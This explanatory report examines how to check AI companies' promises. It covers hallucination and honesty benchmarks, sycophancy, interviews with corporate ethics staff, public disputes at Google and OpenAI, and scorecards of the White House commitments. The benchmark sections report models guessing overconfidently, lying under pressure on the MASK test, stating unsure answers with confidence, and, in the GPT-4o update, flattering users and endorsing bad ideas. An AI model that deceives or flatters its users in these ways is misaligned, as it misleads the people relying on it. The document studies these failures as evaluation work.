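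Wei and colleagues describe a score that makes this judgement explicit. A right answer scores 1 point, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. Model A then scores 50 − 45*k* and B scores 40 − 15*k*, so A scores higher only if *k* is less than one third. AA-Omniscience sets *k* at 1. At *k* = 9 both models would score well below zero, because a model must get 90% of its attempts right to reach zero.

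### Why models guess

Most tests of knowledge count only right answers, so *k*, the number of points lost for a wrong answer, is zero. A model with a 10% chance of being right then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. In general, a guess with a chance *q* of being right is worth *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points on average, which is positive whenever *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% when *k* is 1 and 90% when *k* is 9.

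Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and others (2025), who attribute persistent hallucination to this incentive. When most tests reward guessing, the later stages of training reinforce overconfident answers. The F-score also rewards some guessing. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of the questions asked and the questions attempted, so a guess raises it on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Model A would raise its score on average by guessing whenever it had at least a 26% chance of being right.

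OpenAI's own results from 2024 resemble the worked example. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and 36% wrong, and declined 35%. GPT-4o had the higher accuracy and the higher F-score. If the scoring had added a point for each right answer and subtracted a point for each wrong one, Claude would have been ahead, with −7 per 100 questions to GPT-4o's −23.

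Developers can do something about this, because a model's stated confidence gives some indication of its reliability. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer, the answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, although stated confidence was consistently higher than actual accuracy. A developer could measure this gap, correct for it, and have the model decline to answer when its corrected confidence is below some threshold. But this would usually lower the model's accuracy score, which most leaderboards use to rank models.

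### Results for recent models

Stanford HAI's 2026 report gives hallucination rates on the AA-Omniscience benchmark for 26 models as of spring 2026. The rates range from 22% for a test version of xAI's Grok 4.20 to 94% for gpt-oss-20B, a small downloadable model from OpenAI.

Newer models have since taken the lead. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest index (67). The 12-point gap implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which puts its hallucination rate between 51% and 63%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each.

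The hallucination rate is the percentage of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a false answer, not the percentage of all its answers that are false. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. In 2025, the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nearly three times as high, but the two models gave false answers to about the same share of all questions, 24% and 22%, and Fable 5.1 answered about four times as many correctly.

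A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current board, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models when Jackson and colleagues published the test.

The two effects can also cancel out. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Claude Opus 5, and set a record for accuracy, but its index was level with its predecessor Fable 5's. The published percentages imply that it got 1.8 points more of the questions right than Fable 5 and about 1.8 points more of them wrong. An announcement that mentioned only the record would have been accurate but would have left out the increase in wrong answers.

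### Faithfulness to a document

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard for summaries. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles, which it keeps private, and instructs the model to summarise each one using only the information in the article. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise, so it also publishes the share that each model did summarise.

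The rates are much lower than on AA-Omniscience because the model is given the facts and because the rate is calculated over all summaries, including the good ones. The 15 best models in Stanford HAI's report had rates of 1.8% to 5.4%. More capable models don't always do better. When Vectara relaunched the leaderboard in late 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led with 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%.

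A company that cites one of these rates is relying on one AI model's estimate of another's errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which Vectara staff wrote with university researchers, proposes a different AI judge whose ratings match human ratings notably better than those of existing automated methods. The rate also counts all failed summaries equally, whether the model invented a minor detail or a drug dose.

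Faithfulness can conflict with correctness. In the earlier example, a summary that silently corrected the wrong year in the lawyer's memo would be unfaithful. Most lawyers would want the summary to keep the memo's date and flag the problem, but Vectara instructs the model not to use its own knowledge.

Artificial Analysis runs a stricter and more realistic test using 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. Graders check everything the AI agent produces against the source documents. If they find a material hallucination, the agent gets no credit for the task, even if its work meets every other requirement.

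### Honesty under pressure

MASK tests whether a model will say one thing when asked neutrally and another when a falsehood would be convenient. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). Ren and colleagues score each example in four steps:

1. They give the model a task that creates pressure to misstate the fact, such as writing a press statement for someone who would benefit.
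2. They ask about the same fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions.
3. An AI judge works out what each response says about the fact. If the neutral answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.
4. They count a lie if the model made a definite statement under pressure that differs from this belief.

The test compares a model's answers with its own neutral answers, so a model that is consistently wrong can still score as honest. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. Evasive answers don't count as lies, nor do cases where the model has no consistent belief.

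In early 2025, Ren and colleagues tested ten well-known models and found lies in between 27% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2). None of the models was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score of 73% must therefore include many examples in which it was evasive or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

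Newer models do much better. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% for honesty on MASK. That only matched the best earlier Claude models, although Mythos Preview answered 70% of questions correctly on a later version of SimpleQA, compared with about 46% for the previous best. A developer could accurately report the SimpleQA gain as progress on truthfulness, but SimpleQA doesn't measure honesty.

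MASK has several limits as a test of a company's promise. Some of its examples ask the model to write something that would deceive a third party. This is arguably helping a user to lie rather than lying to the user, and a company could promise to prevent only one of these. The test also ignores misleading omissions. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, the automated verdict matched theirs in 86.4% of cases, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

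MASK can also miss dishonesty about how certain a model is. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. If the model's neutral answers vary, MASK records that it has no belief and doesn't count its confident statement as a lie, even though a person who claimed to be certain while unsure would be misleading the listener.

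### Agreeing with the user, and correcting the user

The pressure can also come from the user's opinion. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user against the facts. A simple way to test for it is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once after the user has suggested a wrong answer. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in the neutral version and switches to the user's wrong answer on 20 of those 80, its sycophancy rate is 25%. The user must not offer new evidence, because that might make changing the answer reasonable. Ren and colleagues excluded claims of new evidence from MASK for the same reason.

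Ren and colleagues cite tests from 2022 in which models showed this tendency by changing their answers to appeal to different audiences. Stanford HAI describes INTIMA, a more recent benchmark of 368 prompts about companionship. Across four models, responses that encouraged companionship were more common than responses that maintained boundaries. The first category includes unwarranted agreement with users, but also acting human and isolating users from other people, so the result is only indirect evidence of sycophancy.

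In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which millions of people were using, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the other results looked good. Anthropic lists sycophancy among the subjects it investigated for its Claude Opus 4.5 system card.

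KaBLE, a benchmark by Suzgun and others, found that models often fail to acknowledge what a user believes, a fault nearly the opposite of sycophancy. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, some of which test for this. If a user says "I believe that whales are fish" and asks whether they believe it, the right answer is yes. The models often corrected the claim instead, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

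GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones that the user stated in the first person. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Among the 24 models in the study, GPT-4o and later models averaged 62.6% on first-person false beliefs, and earlier models averaged 52.5%. When the false belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that…", the later models averaged 95% and the earlier ones 79%.

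GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, so these results are weak evidence about today's leading models. The fault they reveal still matters for anyone designing a test. A psychiatrist who uses an assistant to take notes needs an accurate record of what the patient believes, even if the belief is false. A good reply to the user in the example would acknowledge that they hold the belief and add that whales are mammals. A developer that trained only against sycophancy might get a model that corrects people when they have asked for something else.

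### Who writes the answer key

Every score for correctness depends on somebody's answer key. For each SimpleQA question, one of OpenAI's human annotators wrote the question and answer, and a second answered it independently. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. A third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, and about 3% of these turned out to have problems, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagreed. A perfect model might therefore score only about 97%. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so the test partly measures agreement with Wikipedia.

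An AI agent writes the AA-Omniscience questions from published sources, and people review them. In the original study, a Google model graded the answers, including those of other Google models. Jackson and colleagues chose this grader because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did. That is a good reason, but an outsider would have more confidence in a ranking with close scores if graders from several developers produced the same order.

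These tests also leave out contested questions. SimpleQA accepts only questions with a single indisputable answer, and MASK avoids subjects that are subjective or widely debated. This is sensible for a benchmark, but people who worry about whether AI is truthful often have contested subjects in mind. Someone who asks whether immigration lowers wages needs to know what economists have found and where they disagree, which a short answer key cannot capture.

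Some developers instead publish tests of political even-handedness. One of Anthropic's system cards reports on even-handedness alongside BBQ, a test of social bias. In the method Anthropic described in November 2025, a model receives pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite political sides, and an AI grader judges whether the model was equally helpful with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and Grok 4 at 96%. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the grader, but it published results that put competitors ahead and released the prompts so that others could repeat the work.

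OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure would be small even if political answers were fairly often biased. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

Even-handedness is different from truth. A model should not give equal support to the claims that vaccines cause autism and that they don't, because the evidence is overwhelmingly against the first. Someone therefore has to decide which topics deserve equal treatment, and people can dispute that decision just as they can dispute an answer key. A developer could at least publish its list of topics so that critics can object to particular entries.

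### What a company could promise

A company cannot honestly promise that its language model will never say anything false, but it could promise how often a named version of the model will answer correctly and incorrectly on a named test. For example, it could say, "Version 3 of our model, at its default setting and without web search, will answer at least 60% of the questions on AA-Omniscience v1.1 correctly and no more than 15% incorrectly."

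Both numbers are necessary, because with only the 15% limit the company could keep its promise by making the model decline every question, and with only the 60% minimum it could let the model guess. Stating errors as a share of all questions also avoids the confusion that hallucination rates cause.

The version of the test matters as much as the version of the model. When Artificial Analysis introduced v1.1 in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. A company that had promised a score on "AA-Omniscience" without specifying a version could therefore have broken its promise. The model's settings matter too, since Claude Fable 5.2's index is 67, 65 or 64 depending on how much effort the user selects.

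As with a fairness promise, the test also has to be large. On 6,000 questions, an error rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The developer must also not have trained the model on the answers. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the average scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points, which suggests that models have gained little from any training on the public questions.

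Such a promise could be shown false, and an independent firm already runs the test. But developers seldom report these results themselves, and a company that broke the promise would face consequences only if customers, a contract or a court imposed them.

A test score is also a poor estimate of how often a product misleads its users. The AA-Omniscience questions are deliberately difficult, and the model has to answer them without looking anything up, so its error rate on the test could be much higher than in ordinary use. Errors could be more common in long reports than in short answers, and Wei and colleagues left open whether models that answer short questions accurately are also accurate in long responses full of facts.

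A company could make a promise about the product itself by having independent experts check a random sample of factual claims every three months, from the conversations of users who had agreed to this. It would publish how many claims were checked and how many were false. The experts would need a separate category for claims on which the evidence is divided, and the company would have to publish the size of that category too. Otherwise, it could reduce its error rate by calling more of its mistakes contested.

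## What people inside companies report

Employees who work on AI ethics mostly report that their colleagues agree with them, but that their advice is often overridden to meet a launch date or a business target. Surveys of managers are more encouraging, showing that more firms have responsible AI policies than a year earlier. Both accounts can be accurate, because a firm can adopt a policy without giving anyone the authority to delay a product.

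### Ethics staff without authority

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers included four people with machine learning jobs and no ethics role to learn how others saw the ethics staff. The employers ranged in size from about 6,000 staff to hundreds of thousands. The researchers changed all the names.

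Research inside companies found that practice often did not match policy. Ethics staff tried to close the gap by persuading people one at a time, because they generally could not require a product team to change anything. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, identified the most influential members of a product team before he presented his results. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product.

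Persuasion sometimes worked, but it made the results depend on who was on the product team. Ethics staff put more effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. This is a bad way to decide which products get scrutiny, since an indifferent team may be building the riskiest one. Siva, a director at a large company, told the researchers that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

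Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Six replies are far too few to estimate how common this is, but they would be surprising if responsible AI teams reviewed most products at those firms.

An earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), found much the same in interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. More than half worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models heading for release.

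Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the threat of legal trouble. Some practitioners therefore asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, which had investigated the COMPAS software, found out about a problem. This tactic suggests that journalists can influence products they never write about, though it probably works less well for products they are unlikely to examine.

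### Why product work usually wins

Product managers control the time and money that an ethics review needs, and their bosses expect them to launch on schedule. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams would say they had no time and had to launch. Teams also tended to ask for advice after they had trained a model, when changing direction meant missing the deadline. Ethics staff reported better experiences when they joined at the design stage.

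Companies also judge teams by numbers that leave out fairness, such as revenue, monthly users and clicks. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to look for evidence that harm from the platform would cost more than slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there. A company can measure a rise in clicks within days, but harm to people outside the company may take years to appear and may never reduce its revenue. If ethics staff have to prove that a feature will lose the company money, the company will usually release it.

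Some practitioners in Rakova and colleagues' study argued that fixing a problem before launch costs less than repairing the damage afterwards. This argument can persuade a manager when the company would pay for the damage, but it fails when the harm falls on somebody else, such as a job applicant who never learns why a tool rejected them.

When ethics staff gave engineers tools for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%. Often no law or agreed standard specified one. A company that promises fairness without setting a target leaves its most junior staff to choose one.

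Frequent reorganisations make persuasion harder still. James had three bosses during a three-month internship, and he could not find out what his predecessors had already tried. Reorganisations can also break up the relationships that ethics staff depend on. If every launch required a reviewer's signature, the reviewer would lose much less in a reorganisation, because the next product manager would need the signature too.

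Employees who object also take a personal risk, because companies promote people for meeting launch dates and targets. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer, left because he expected to have to become a whistle-blower one day, with no protection. Interviewees said the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised groups, who were also among the most committed to the work. Rakova and colleagues noted signs of stress in some interviews, and some of their participants had left their organisations by October 2020, although people leave jobs for many reasons.

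*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same interviews, argued that regulation could give executives a reason to prioritise ethics and could protect staff who raise problems. The interviewees agreed that fines would get executives' attention, but some feared crude rules, such as a requirement that every platform collect demographic data about its users.

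### What practitioners wanted from a checklist

If ethics work fails because it is informal, a formal procedure might help. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) explored this with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The researchers began with 14 interviews and drafted a fairness checklist that covered six stages, from first idea to maintenance after launch. In workshops, participants commented on each item and marked the ones that would be easy or difficult for their team. The researchers revised the checklist and repeated the exercise with a second group, who also discussed storyboards of how a company might use it.

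Participants mainly wanted permission to object. One complained that there was no checkpoint where someone was supposed to speak up, so the only option was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Others wanted something like the "big red button" in software security, which lets an employee stop a release without becoming known as a troublemaker. One participant had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users. Teams at that company used to ship products despite such problems, but now "they definitely block shipping".

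The practitioners also feared that a checklist would make fairness look like a matter of compliance, and that teams might do the minimum for each item and consider the product fair. One participant warned that any item with a numerical target would be easy to game. Madaio and colleagues therefore left out numerical thresholds. They instead instruct teams to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms and to define their own fairness criteria.

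This design may produce better discussions, but it makes the result hard for outsiders to judge. A completed checklist without a threshold cannot show that a product failed, so outsiders can infer little about how fair a product will be from a promise to complete one. Adding a threshold would solve that problem but bring back the danger of gaming. A company could use open questions while a team designs the product, then have people outside the team run a fixed test before release. The team would no longer judge its own product, though it would still have a reason to optimise for the test.

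Participants also wanted each team to adapt the checklist to its product, which would make teams harder to compare. They expected fairness to be hard to monitor after launch, because teams typically tracked revenue, speed and user numbers but not fairness. A team might therefore pass a fairness test at launch and not notice if the product later became less fair.

The study shows what practitioners wanted, but not whether the checklist improved any product. The researchers planned pilot projects to find that out. Ali and colleagues' interviews offer some encouragement. A small minority of their interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment early in development and sent sensitive uses to a committee for approval. Those interviewees usually viewed the process favourably, and they thought it caught problems that employees without ethics training would have missed.

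Some practitioners wanted veto power, not only a checklist. Rakova and colleagues ran a conference workshop in which 13 small groups redesigned an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels a veto, from individual employees to outside board members, and making any decision to stop a system final. This would give ethics staff the authority most of them lacked, but it could let one mistaken or overcautious person block a useful product. A veto that a committee has to confirm within a few days might be more workable.

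### Newer and larger surveys

The interviews took place before most companies had adopted generative AI. More recently, for *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They recruited 276 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the rest through online forums and social media. About three quarters of the respondents had experience of developing AI.

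Of the participants with this experience, 68% said they considered AI ethics principles "always" or "often" in their work, and 12% said "rarely" or "never". They considered privacy more than any other principle. About 92% of managers considered the principles at least occasionally, compared with 85% of developers and 75% of requirements analysts, who work out what a system needs to do. People at multinational companies and startups were the least familiar with the principles, but the differences between types of employer were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running multiple tests.

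The survey answers are compatible with the interviews. Ali and colleagues' interviewees also found that most product staff were willing to think about ethics. Problems arose when acting on it would delay a launch, and the survey's question about how often people consider principles does not measure that. A developer who thinks about fairness every day but always puts the deadline first could truthfully answer "always".

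Baldwin and colleagues also found that people who knew more about AI regulations and governance initiatives were more familiar with the principles and considered them more often. People may have learned about ethics through regulation, or those who already cared about ethics may have read about regulation. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

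In June 2026 the Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, and Acteon, a training and communications company, published interviews with senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology roles. The interviews covered how employees use generative AI, not how developers build it. According to Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026), many of the leaders said their organisations put little emphasis on training staff to think critically about what AI produces. Some described workplaces where adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly.

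The study identified three tensions: between enabling staff to use AI and controlling them, between approving a tool and holding people accountable for using it, and between efficiency and workplace culture. For anyone checking a framework, the most important finding is that some leaders had no clear way to verify how their employees used AI. Such a company cannot know whether its staff follow its published principles.

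The largest source of evidence on organisations is McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, rates responsible AI "maturity" on a four-point scale. At level 1 a firm has developed basic practices, at level 2 it is integrating them, at level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 it has a comprehensive programme that is fully working. The average was 2.3, so the typical firm did not yet have all the practices it needed, even by its own account.

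Stanford HAI published more of the survey's results, and they do not all point the same way.

| Measure | Previous round | Latest round |
|---|---|---|
| Average maturity, from 1 to 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Firms with no responsible AI policy | 24% | 11% |
| Firms actively reducing risks to equity and fairness | 29% | 22% |
| Firms that rated their response to AI incidents "good" or "excellent", among those that had incidents | 67% | 42% |

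The third row is striking because fairness is the most common promise in company principles. More firms had a policy, but fewer were working on fairness, the risk that ethics staff had found hardest to get product teams to prioritise. Part of the fall could be due to a different mix of firms in the two rounds. The last row is less certain, because only 8% of organisations reported any incidents. That is about 40 firms in the latest round, which gives the 42% a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points.

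### How both pictures can be true

Suppose 24 of 100 firms have no responsible AI policy. A year later, 13 of the 24 have written one, but none of the 13 has given its ethics staff the power to delay a launch. A survey of policies would accurately show that the share of firms without one had fallen from 24% to 11%, even though the ethics staff at those 13 firms could truthfully report that nothing had changed in their work.

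McKinsey's results suggest something like this is happening. Only about a third of organisations reached level 3 in strategy, governance, or controls on AI agents, while scores for data and technology were higher. Deciding who may overrule a product manager takes longer than buying a testing tool, and it means somebody loses power.

The two kinds of study also reached different people. Ali and colleagues' interviewees said their main problem was a lack of support from leadership. In McKinsey's survey, only 14% of respondents listed a lack of executive support as a main obstacle, while 59% listed gaps in knowledge and training. McKinsey's respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or were experts in it, so many of them were probably among the leaders whose support the ethics staff wanted. Executives may have become more supportive since the interviews, but the survey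 result may also be low because people rarely name themselves as an obstacle.

Part of the improvement is probably real. Microsoft now reviews hundreds of sensitive uses a year, whereas in 2019 many of Rakova and colleagues' participants were doing this kind of work in their spare time. A written policy also gives employees something to quote, as Google's staff did over Dragonfly. The surveys are good evidence that firms have set up more processes for responsible AI, but weak evidence that these processes change what firms release.

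### Three public disputes

Most of the disagreements interviewees describe stay private. Three that became public show more about how ethics staff and advisers lose influence, although the people involved dispute what happened.

In 2019, Google dissolved its outside advisory council nine days after announcing it. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They objected to her views on transgender people and immigrants. James replied in the Washington Post that she had wanted to help and had met with hostility, and that a company serving people of all opinions should listen to more than one side. Google said the council could not work as intended in the current environment and that the company would find other ways to get outside views.

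Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and set conditions for staying. According to Google, she said she would leave if it did not meet the conditions, and it accepted her resignation. Gebru says that she had offered to discuss a leaving date later and that Google fired her.

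Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at shorter notice. More than 1,200 employees signed a letter of protest within days. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had made some employees doubt their place at the company, but he did not say that Google had fired Gebru. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

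**OpenAI's safety researchers, 2026.** On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Both accounts come from the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

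According to the same article, Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

### What a single dispute can prove

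Both sides of a dispute can still agree on some facts. Nobody denies that Google's managers could order its ethics researchers to withdraw a paper, or that Google could close its council before the council had met. If a company had promised that its ethics researchers could publish without management's permission, one agreed case like Gebru's would show that the promise was false. But a single case cannot show how often managers intervene, or whether another company would behave the same way.

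Insider testimony also seldom shows why a company acted. A company would say that an employee broke the rules whether it was punishing a critic or fairly enforcing a confidentiality rule, so the stated reason is weak evidence for either explanation. A better test is whether the company treats other people who do the same thing in the same way. Gebru's colleagues made this argument when they said that Google often approved papers at short notice. In OpenAI's case, it would help to know whether employees who shared similar information for commercial reasons kept their jobs. An independent investigator could find this out, but only with access to the company's records.

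The council never gave any advice, so it is weak evidence about whether Google would have listened to its advisers. It is better evidence about the influence of Google's employees, who had no formal say in the council's membership but helped end it in just over a week. James's complaint matters even to people who see this as staff holding a company to its values, since the same pressure could remove an adviser whose views they share.

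Disputes also affect people who took no part in them. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees cited Gebru's departure as evidence of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds take in this field. An employee who believes that Google fired Gebru over her paper may keep quiet about a problem even if that belief is mistaken. The OpenAI researchers' fear is therefore plausible, but only evidence from the staff who remain, such as an anonymous survey, could confirm it.

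### Who answers and who stays silent

The interview studies can't show what share of ethics staff have these experiences. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and all three teams relied partly on participants or contacts to recommend others. The results could make companies look worse than they are if frustrated employees were keener to talk, or better if employees with the most to lose refused. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, so the companies with the strictest secrecy may be missing from the evidence.

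Confidentiality also limits what anyone can check. The researchers had to hide names and employers to protect the participants, so a company cannot answer specific criticisms and a reader cannot tell whether two complaints concern the same team. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews and relied on notes for the others. The three studies agree on their main findings, which makes those findings more credible because the teams worked separately and asked somewhat different questions. But all three depend on what people said, and none followed a product through development to see which advice the company took.

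Some of the researchers worked in the industry they were studying. One of Ali's co-authors was at Google, three of Madaio's were at Microsoft, and Rakova's team came from Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI. These ties may have helped them gain people's trust. Their findings are unflattering to companies, but the ties could still have affected whom they reached and which questions they asked.

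McKinsey's survey has the opposite problem, because many of its respondents were rating programmes they ran or paid for. Firms with a clear owner for responsible AI, such as a dedicated governance team, had an average maturity score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for firms without one. Clear ownership may improve a firm's practices, but the owners may also have filled in the survey and rated their own work. The survey also had no responses from China, which has many of the world's leading AI developers.

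In a better study, researchers would separately ask an ethics reviewer and a product manager at the same company how many launches a review had delayed, changed or stopped in the past year. They would then check both answers against the company's release records to see who was right if the two disagreed.

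## Scoring companies from the public record

Outsiders can also compare a company's promises with what it publishes. Several research groups do this by turning promises into indicators, which are narrow questions with definite answers, and counting how many a company meets. The resulting scorecards are good evidence of how much companies disclose but weaker evidence of how they behave, and a score can change a great deal with the scoring rules.

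### From a White House promise to thirty questions

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test their systems before release, share information about risks, protect their model weights, and help outsiders report weaknesses. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) They also agreed to label AI-generated content, report what their systems can and cannot do, research the risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

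The White House set up no way to check whether the companies did any of this. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, therefore scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. They worked in five steps:

1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the wording of the commitments.
2. They wrote criteria for meeting each indicator, and refined these as disagreements came up.
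3. They collected the companies' own documents, by hand and with an AI search tool. They did not use news reports or leaks.
4. Two researchers separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator, with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.
5. They divided each company's points by 30, so every indicator counts equally.

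The seventh commitment, on the risks to society, became four indicators.

| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | Naming such a team and giving it the resources and authority to deal with risks | 2 of 16 |
| Advance AI safety research | Producing research, or tools for safeguards and safety tests | 12 of 16 |
| Advance privacy | Reducing privacy risks from generated text or stored user data | 10 of 16 |
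| Protect children | Taking steps such as working with child protection groups against sexual abuse material | 11 of 16 |

The heading of the seventh commitment mentions research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but none of its four indicators covers bias. Adobe got no point for its published research on fairness because Wang and colleagues did not count it as safety research. Google got full marks on this commitment, but a company could do the same without doing any research on fairness. Bias does come up under other commitments, such as the one on public reporting.

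Yes-or-no scoring also makes some cases hard to decide. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. They were much stricter about helping citizens to understand AI, an indicator that no company met. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no point because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities and not its nature, limitations and impact. Another team could reasonably have decided both cases the other way.

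### The White House results

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, or four points out of 30, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least 15 months before it.

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. They may have taken the commitments more seriously, but they are also large developers with the staff to document what they do. Membership also earned points, because the forum lets companies share information about risks.

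Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% for this commitment in their summary and 22.9% in their detailed results. The difference seems to come from how Palantir is scored, since as far as the researchers knew it did not develop frontier models. The average is 17% if Palantir gets a zero and 22.9% if it gets full marks by default.

The same default had a larger effect on scores for the commitment to label AI-generated images and audio. Companies averaged 92% on it, but half of them made no image or audio models and got all four points automatically. If the researchers had left out indicators that did not apply, Palantir's total would have fallen from 14 out of 30 (47%) to 7 out of 23 (30%), and Nvidia's from 15 out of 30 (50%) to 11 out of 26 (42%). That would have been fairer, since a company hasn't kept a promise just because the promise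 doesn't apply to it.

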